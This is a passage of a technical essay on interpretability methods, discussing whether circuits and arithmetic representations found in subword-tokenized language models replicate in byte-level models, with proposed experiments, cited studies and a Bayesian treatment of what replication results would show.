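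The best evidence for the last digit comes from Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They compared Llama 3 8B with Mistral 7B, which gives each digit its own token, as a byte model does. For each digit of a number, they trained a probe that maps the hidden state at the last position to a point on a circle. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200. From the fourth layer onwards, the probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for most other bases stayed below about 20%.

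In Mistral, the state at the 7 of 347 therefore also contains information about the 3 and the 4. Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses such information only in Llama, where 347 is one token. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit. A random number would match it 0.1% of the time, so the circles have some causal role, but the model evidently relies on other information too.

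On bytes, the test should target the tens digit. The remainder of 347 after division by 2, 5 or 10 depends only on the 7, which is already in the input at that position. An experiment could have four steps:

1. Train a probe on the state at the last digit to place the tens digit on a circle, and test it on numbers that it has not seen.
2. Run the model on "347+231=" and check that it writes 578.
3. Run it again, but rotate the state at the 7 by 36° in the plane found by the probe, so that the tens digit changes from 4 to 5.
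4. Supply the first digit of the answer, 5, and check whether the model's next digit changes from 7 to 8, as in 357 + 231 = 588.

Rotations of other sizes should produce the corresponding digits, and a rotation of the same size in a random plane should not. If the rotation doesn't change the output, the model may be reading the 4 from the 4's own position, which the researcher can test by patching the whole number, as with names. Ordinary patching from "357+231=" at the 7 would show whether the state there carries the tens digit, but only the rotation tests whether the model stores that digit as an angle.

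### Writing the answer one digit at a time

Byte models also write answers differently from Llama. At the equals sign, Llama must determine all of 578, whereas a byte model must determine only the 5. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated this difference from how the model reads the question. They trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition with every combination of digit tokens and whole-number tokens. The models wrote the units digit first, so they did not need to look ahead for a carry. The accuracy figures are averages for the five best checkpoints of each kind.

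| Question | Answer | Correct answers | Answer digits a linear probe could read at "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | First only |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | First only |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three, the units less clearly |

The form of the answer affected what the model had computed by the equals sign, while the form of the question had almost no effect. In a byte model, a researcher might find no helix representing the full sum at the equals sign, even if the model added each pair of digits with the same Clock algorithm. For byte models, the claim should be that each position represents the next digit of the answer.

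Normal digit order complicates this, because carries travel from right to left. The answer to 347 + 252 is 599, but the answer to 347 + 253 is 600, so changing the last digit of a problem can change the first digit of its answer. When Baeumel and colleagues trained models to write the hundreds first, probes at the equals sign could read more of what came next. In the models with digits throughout, probe accuracy for the tens digit rose from 11% to 29%, compared with 10% for guessing. These models solved every test problem, so they evidently learned what they needed about the carry, even though the probes usually couldn't read the next digit.

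Larger models show a similar contrast. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 that each respond to one digit position. In Llama 3 8B, they replaced the units group's activations during 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773, which should change the answer to 573. Across such pairs, the model's top choice was the intended answer 51% of the time for the units group, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. When the new units digit should also have produced a carry, the tens digit mostly stayed the same, so the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

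Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, had only one dominant group of neurons at the equals sign, which controlled the hundreds digit, the first to be written. A group for the tens appeared in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank, perhaps because the model uses it only to check for a carry. There was no group for the units. The causal evidence is weaker here than in Llama because the hundreds group contained 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer, and replacing it changed most of the computation.

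Small models trained on digits provide the clearest evidence that models carry. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that the first layer of a two-layer model mostly adds digits in the same position. Attention in the second layer then identifies where a carry is needed, and the final MLP adds it. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a model that processes each digit in a separate stream and fails on a rare kind of sum. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) trained 46 small models on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, with extra examples of long chains of carries. Many exceeded 99.999% accuracy. Interventions supported an algorithm that works from left to right and combines the carries from single digits before it writes the answer.

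At least one model with a small vocabulary seems to work differently. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a model on binary addition and multiplication and concluded that it converts the digits into a value, computes with that value and converts the result back. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found no single general algorithm in Gemma-2-2b, whose method changed with the number of digits.

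Carrying and periodic features can also occur together. In 347 + 285, the tens column gives 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so the model must write 3 and carry 1. A circle can represent the addition that gives the 3, because it wraps around at 10, but the carry needs a separate step. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found a ring that represents the carry itself in a small multiplication model whose answers have a space before each digit. The ring appeared at the spaces, where the model predicts the next digit. In a byte model, the characters between numbers may therefore matter as much as the digits.

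A brief search found no mechanistic study of addition in a model trained on the bytes of ordinary text. The small digit-level models read numbers much as a byte model would, but they learned only arithmetic. Mistral and Gemma learned from text, but with subword tokens for everything except digits. A byte model that can add reliably would have learned from ordinary text without subword tokens, and researchers could test it for both circles and carries.

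## What a successful or failed replication shows

Suppose a researcher looks for the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small in a byte model and finds it. The result bears on two different questions:

- Can this kind of mechanism arise without a subword vocabulary?
- Is the particular circuit in GPT-2 small an artefact of GPT-2's tokenizer?

Finding the mechanism in a byte model would show that this kind of mechanism can form without subword tokens, because one convincing case is enough. Either result would be only indirect evidence about whether GPT-2's own circuit depends on its tokenizer, which is a question of what GPT-2 would have learned from text segmented differently. A byte model could learn to track the repeated name even if the positions and number of heads in GPT-2's circuit depended on names being single tokens. A byte model could also solve IOI in some other way, even if GPT-2 would have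 learned the same circuit with most other subword vocabularies.

### Changing the segmentation for the original model

A more direct test of GPT-2's own circuit is to give GPT-2 the same text split into different tokens. Its vocabulary includes single letters, so a researcher can enter "John" as four tokens and check whether the same heads still perform the same functions at the final token, "n". The weights stay the same, so differences in training can't affect the comparison.

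This experiment tests how the circuit operates, not how it arose. The circuit may survive only because earlier layers have rebuilt the usual token. Yang and colleagues found such rebuilding in subword models given single characters or randomly segmented text. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the circuit's heads may have received a badly assembled name. The researcher should first compare the state at the "n" with the state for the ordinary "John" token. If the two are close and the circuit still fails, the problem is more likely to be in the circuit itself.

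*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of giving a string its own token, without training a second model. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens to the vocabulary one at a time. If it stops at 32,000, the next string in line has no token of its own, although it is probably about as common as the last string to get one. A sudden change in the model's predictions at this cutoff therefore estimates the effect of having a token. The paper found that, on average, having its own token made a string up to 17 times as probable in small models, and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters.

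These figures concern probabilities, but a researcher could use the same comparison to test a circuit by measuring how strongly the name mover heads attend to names just inside and just outside the vocabulary. A jump at the cutoff would be evidence that the heads treat a name differently because it is one token. However, the estimate would apply only to names near the cutoff, and there may be few of those.

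### Weighing a result with likelihoods

A replication in a byte model can still change how likely it is that the original mechanism is tokenizer-independent. Here, "independent" means that the mechanism would also arise on bytes, and "dependent" means that it would not. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | independent) / P(result | dependent)

Suppose it seems equally likely beforehand that a mechanism depends on tokenization or is independent of it. Suppose also that the replication would succeed with probability 0.7 if the mechanism is independent and 0.3 if it is dependent. A success then multiplies the odds of independence by 0.7/0.3, which raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.70. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, which lowers the probability to 0.30.

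All the numbers in this table are invented, and every row starts from even odds:

| Experiment | P(success), independent | P(success), dependent | Independence after success | Independence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte model trained from scratch | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Byteified model with inherited weights | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| From scratch, with controls against false matches | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
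| From scratch, but weak at the task | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

With inherited weights, a success is almost as likely in either case, so neither a success nor a failure changes the odds much. Inheritance would probably raise the 0.7 as well, but the change in the odds depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which would stay close to 1.

Better controls can provide more evidence than a second replication. Suppose a replication has a 0.7 probability of succeeding if the mechanism does not depend on tokenization and a 0.3 probability if it does. Starting from even odds, two independent successes multiply the odds that the mechanism does not depend on tokenization by about 5.4, which raises the probability to 0.84. One success with the better controls multiplies the odds by 7, which raises the probability to 0.88. Successes in two byte models that share a weakness, such as hash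 embeddings, would not be independent.

### Reasons to doubt a success

Anything that can produce a match when the mechanism still depends on tokenization raises the 0.3. For example, the byte model may rebuild words before the circuit acts. During copying, BYTE-1B's attention was concentrated near the ends of words, so its later layers may work on units similar to a tokenizer's. A circuit in those layers would then operate on words in both models.

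This narrows the conclusion without overturning it. The mechanism arose without a subword vocabulary, since no tokenizer marked the words for the byte model. But the result would not extend to ways of splitting text that prevent a model from assembling words. Researchers could check whether the mechanism acts only at word ends and whether it also forms in languages written without spaces.

Hash embeddings and patches give a byte-level model ready-made units larger than a byte. If a circuit needs one vector per name, the hash embedding tables may provide it, which could be tested by comparing models trained with and without them. A successful replication with the tables would still show that the circuit doesn't depend on byte-pair encoding's selection of strings by frequency, because the tables cover every string of certain lengths. BLT's patches allow a similar conclusion, because their boundaries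 don't come from a subword vocabulary either.

In a byteified model such as Bolmo, a circuit may have been inherited from the original model. If the same heads in the same layers perform the same function in Bolmo and Olmo 3, inheritance is by far the most likely explanation. This result would still show that the circuit works when new layers build its input from bytes. To study how the circuit arises, researchers need a model trained from random weights, such as EvaByte or the byte model in TokSuite.

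Models can also resemble each other because they learned from similar text. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that dividing a text differently doesn't change its total entropy, as long as the original can be recovered. Lesci and colleagues prove that if training always produced perfect models, having a token for a string would not change the string's probability. Good models should therefore behave alike whatever mechanisms they use. Similar text can also produce matching internal features. The Fourier spikes, for example, appear even in a table of word counts.

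Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, provide a useful baseline for this kind of similarity. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters that has the same tokenizer and training text. In each model they trained sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state into many features, only a few of them active at once. For every Pythia feature, they then searched for the Mamba feature whose activity over a million tokens correlated with it best:

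| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Two Pythia models with different random seeds | 0.76 |
| Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average correlation only slightly more than changing the seed. But the feature pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple ones that respond to individual tokens, such as prefixes, punctuation marks or digits. Both models read the same tokens, so some of this agreement probably comes directly from the input. A byte model would receive different input at each position, so the high average might not carry over.

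As controls, the researcher can measure the same similarity in a system that can't have the mechanism, such as a table of counts or an untrained network, and intervene on the matching feature to see whether the model uses it.

### Searching until something matches

A successful replication could still be due to luck, because the search tests many heads. GPT-2 small has 144. If each had a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, independently of the others, at least one would pass in about three quarters of experiments. In a byte model with as many heads, "John" and the space after it provide five positions where each head could act. That makes 720 combinations of head and position, so a lucky match would be almost certain under the same assumptions.

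More flexible methods can find a match in any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. It has four steps:

1. A reversible function converts the network's hidden state into a new set of numbers, with some of them assigned to each variable in the algorithm.
2. The researcher replaces the numbers for one variable, such as the repeated name, with those from another input.
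3. The function runs in reverse to produce a new hidden state, and the network continues from there.
4. The researcher checks whether the output is the one that the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

The method learns the function from data. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the function can be arbitrarily complex. They also reached 100% agreement on IOI in language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the agreement must have come from the function rather than from the networks.

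The problem disappears if the function has to be linear, but a linear function can miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. But they found that the function needed for perfect agreement became simpler as training progressed, so its complexity can be informative even when the existence of a match is not.

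A name spread over several letters in a byte model seems to justify a more flexible function than a one-token name does in a tokenized model. The best safeguard against a false match is to allow the same kind of function in both models and to fix the candidate positions in advance. Testing the chosen heads on new prompts protects against lucky matches. Running the whole search on an untrained copy of the byte model shows whether the method would have succeeded even without training.

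### Reasons to doubt a failure

Other problems can hide a mechanism that is present, and these lower the 0.7. The simplest is that the byte model may be worse at the task, even when its average score across tasks is higher. BYTE-1B averaged 54.3% on 21 question-answering tasks and SUBWORD-1B averaged 52.8%, but on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, BYTE-1B scored 62.4% and SUBWORD-1B scored 67.1%. A researcher should therefore compare the models on prompts that both answer correctly.

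Unequal training is harder to correct because no way of matching the models is neutral. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, for a given amount of training computation, the best byte models were smaller than the best subword models and were trained on about 3.2 times as many bytes per parameter. If a byte model and a subword model have the same size and training computation, at least one of them is therefore not the best size for that computation. The most practical approach is to test both the BYTE pair and the TokSuite models, because their imbalances are nearly opposite.

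A researcher may also look at the wrong position, which could easily happen with the induction circuit in Mamba. Mamba has no attention heads, but it can complete "Mr D" with "urs" after seeing "Mr D urs ley" earlier in the text. Wang, Ge and colleagues traced how it does this with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect along chosen connections. Most of the effect passed through the running memory of layer 17. A short convolution combined "D" and "urs" and wrote the result into that memory at "ley", one position later than the transformer makes its record.

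Patching the input to this memory at "ley" greatly reduced the score for "urs", while patching it at other positions, including "urs", made little difference. A researcher who tested only the position known from transformers would have reported that the mechanism was absent. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that both models use the same induction algorithm, though they compared the circuits only qualitatively. They also saw signs of the same delay in a preliminary look at indirect object identification (IOI).

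In a byte model, testing only the last letter of a name could miss a mechanism that operates at the following space, so the search should cover every candidate position.

The wrong measuring tool can have the same effect. Wang, Ge and colleagues found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons in Pythia with their nearest equivalents in Mamba. When they later compared sparse autoencoder features from the same models, the average best correlation was 0.74. Several standard tools for studying circuits depend on tokens, including the test of whether a name mover's output points to a single name in the vocabulary. Before using a tool on bytes, a researcher should confirm that its byte version still finds the known circuit in the original subword model. For name movers, this could mean scoring whole strings in GPT-2 and checking that the same heads score highest.

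None of these checks can prove that a mechanism is absent. The most convincing response is to use interventions to find out what the byte model does instead. If they support a different algorithm that accounts for most of the model's performance, the conclusion no longer depends on a failure to find the original mechanism.

### How often circuits fail to replicate anyway

To interpret a mechanism's failure to replicate in a byte-level model, a researcher needs to know how often mechanisms fail to replicate between subword models. That rate depends on what counts as a replication.

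In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads often changed roles. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do IOI.

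To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured the importance of each of its steps throughout training. For the S-inhibition heads, for example, they measured the effect of ablating their connections to the name movers as a share of the effect of ablating everything that feeds into the name movers. The shares were generally above 50% across the steps and stayed stable once the circuit had formed. The name movers and copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of names that have already appeared, accounted for over 70% of the effect on the output.

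The same steps were important in the larger models, but some of the components differed. Pythia-160M didn't use duplicate token heads, whereas the larger models did. Copy suppression heads helped Pythia choose the right name, although they hurt performance in the original GPT-2 circuit. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. It is therefore normal for a replication not to find the same heads or a circuit of the same size, even when the tokenizer stays the same. It would be more surprising if one of the main steps were missing, at least for a simple task like IOI and within this one family of models.

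Circuits can fail to carry over between versions of a task even within a single model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 small and two larger models from the Llama and Qwen families. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two or three people, active or passive sentences, and names or single letters. They found a circuit for each variant separately by keeping the most important 5% of the model's connections.

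They then tested each circuit on another variant of the same task, replacing the activity of all other connections with activity from a different prompt. The score was the share of the model's normal logit difference that the circuit preserved. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. The last column counts both directions for each pair:

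| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way | Failed transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 22 of 42 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 | 76 of 202 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| Completing repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 | 100 of 272 |

In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must name the object in a given box. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object on the list scored 0.93 when the question was about that object and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. The model and its tokenizer were the same in both cases.

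The overall failure rate of 37% mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for three quarters of the pairs, so the differences between tasks are more useful. About half the transfers failed for IOI, but none failed for repeated sequences, the task that induction heads perform. Failing to replicate induction on bytes would therefore be more surprising than failing to replicate IOI, though repeated sequences had only three variants.

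These rates don't apply directly to byte models. Rai and colleagues tested whether the same connections work on new prompts, whereas a researcher studying a byte model looks for new connections that carry out the same algorithm. Two circuits could fail their test and still share an algorithm. A one-way transfer could also mean one circuit contains everything the other needs.

Rai and colleagues' results show that both models in a comparison should receive the same mix of prompts. They found a single circuit in Llama for an equal mixture of addition and entity binding, and it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit that seems to describe one mechanism may therefore combine two, and a byte model might replicate only one of them.

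The 13 subword models in TokSuite would give a better base rate. Suppose a researcher searches for a circuit in these models and in TokSuite's byte model, and only the byte model lacks it. If segmentation made no difference, each of the 14 models would be equally likely to be the exception, so the chance that it would be the byte model is 1 in 14, or about 7%. If four models lacked the circuit, the chance that the byte model would be among them is 4 in 14, or about 29%, so the result would be much weaker evidence that segmentation matters. Even if only the byte model lacked the circuit, the reason could be that it was trained on less text than the others.

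### The strongest conclusion from each result

The conclusions below assume that the relevant controls were in place and that the byte model can do the task, except where noted in the table.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The byte model does the task, but no one has tested its internals | The behaviour doesn't require a subword vocabulary |
| A probe or feature matches in both models, without an intervention | Both models contain similar information, which they may or may not use |
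| Interventions support the same algorithm in a flat byte model trained from scratch without hash embeddings | This kind of mechanism can arise without a subword vocabulary |
| The same, but only in models with hash embeddings or patches | The mechanism doesn't require a subword vocabulary, but may need larger units from another source |
| The same, but only in a byteified model | The inherited circuit can work when the text arrives as bytes |
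| The original circuit still works when its own model reads differently split text | The circuit can operate on other segmentations, perhaps after the model rebuilds its usual tokens |
| The original circuit fails on split text, but the model still answers correctly | The model has another way to do the task on that segmentation |
| No match in the byte model, and several matched subword models also lack the circuit | None about tokenization |
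| No match in the byte model, but nearly all matched subword models have the circuit | Reading bytes probably makes the circuit less likely to form under these training conditions |
| Interventions support a different algorithm in the byte model | The task doesn't require the original algorithm; tokenization is one possible cause of the difference |
| The circuit changes steadily with patch length in otherwise matched models | The form of the circuit depends on segmentation within the tested range |
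| The byte model can't do the task | None about the mechanism |
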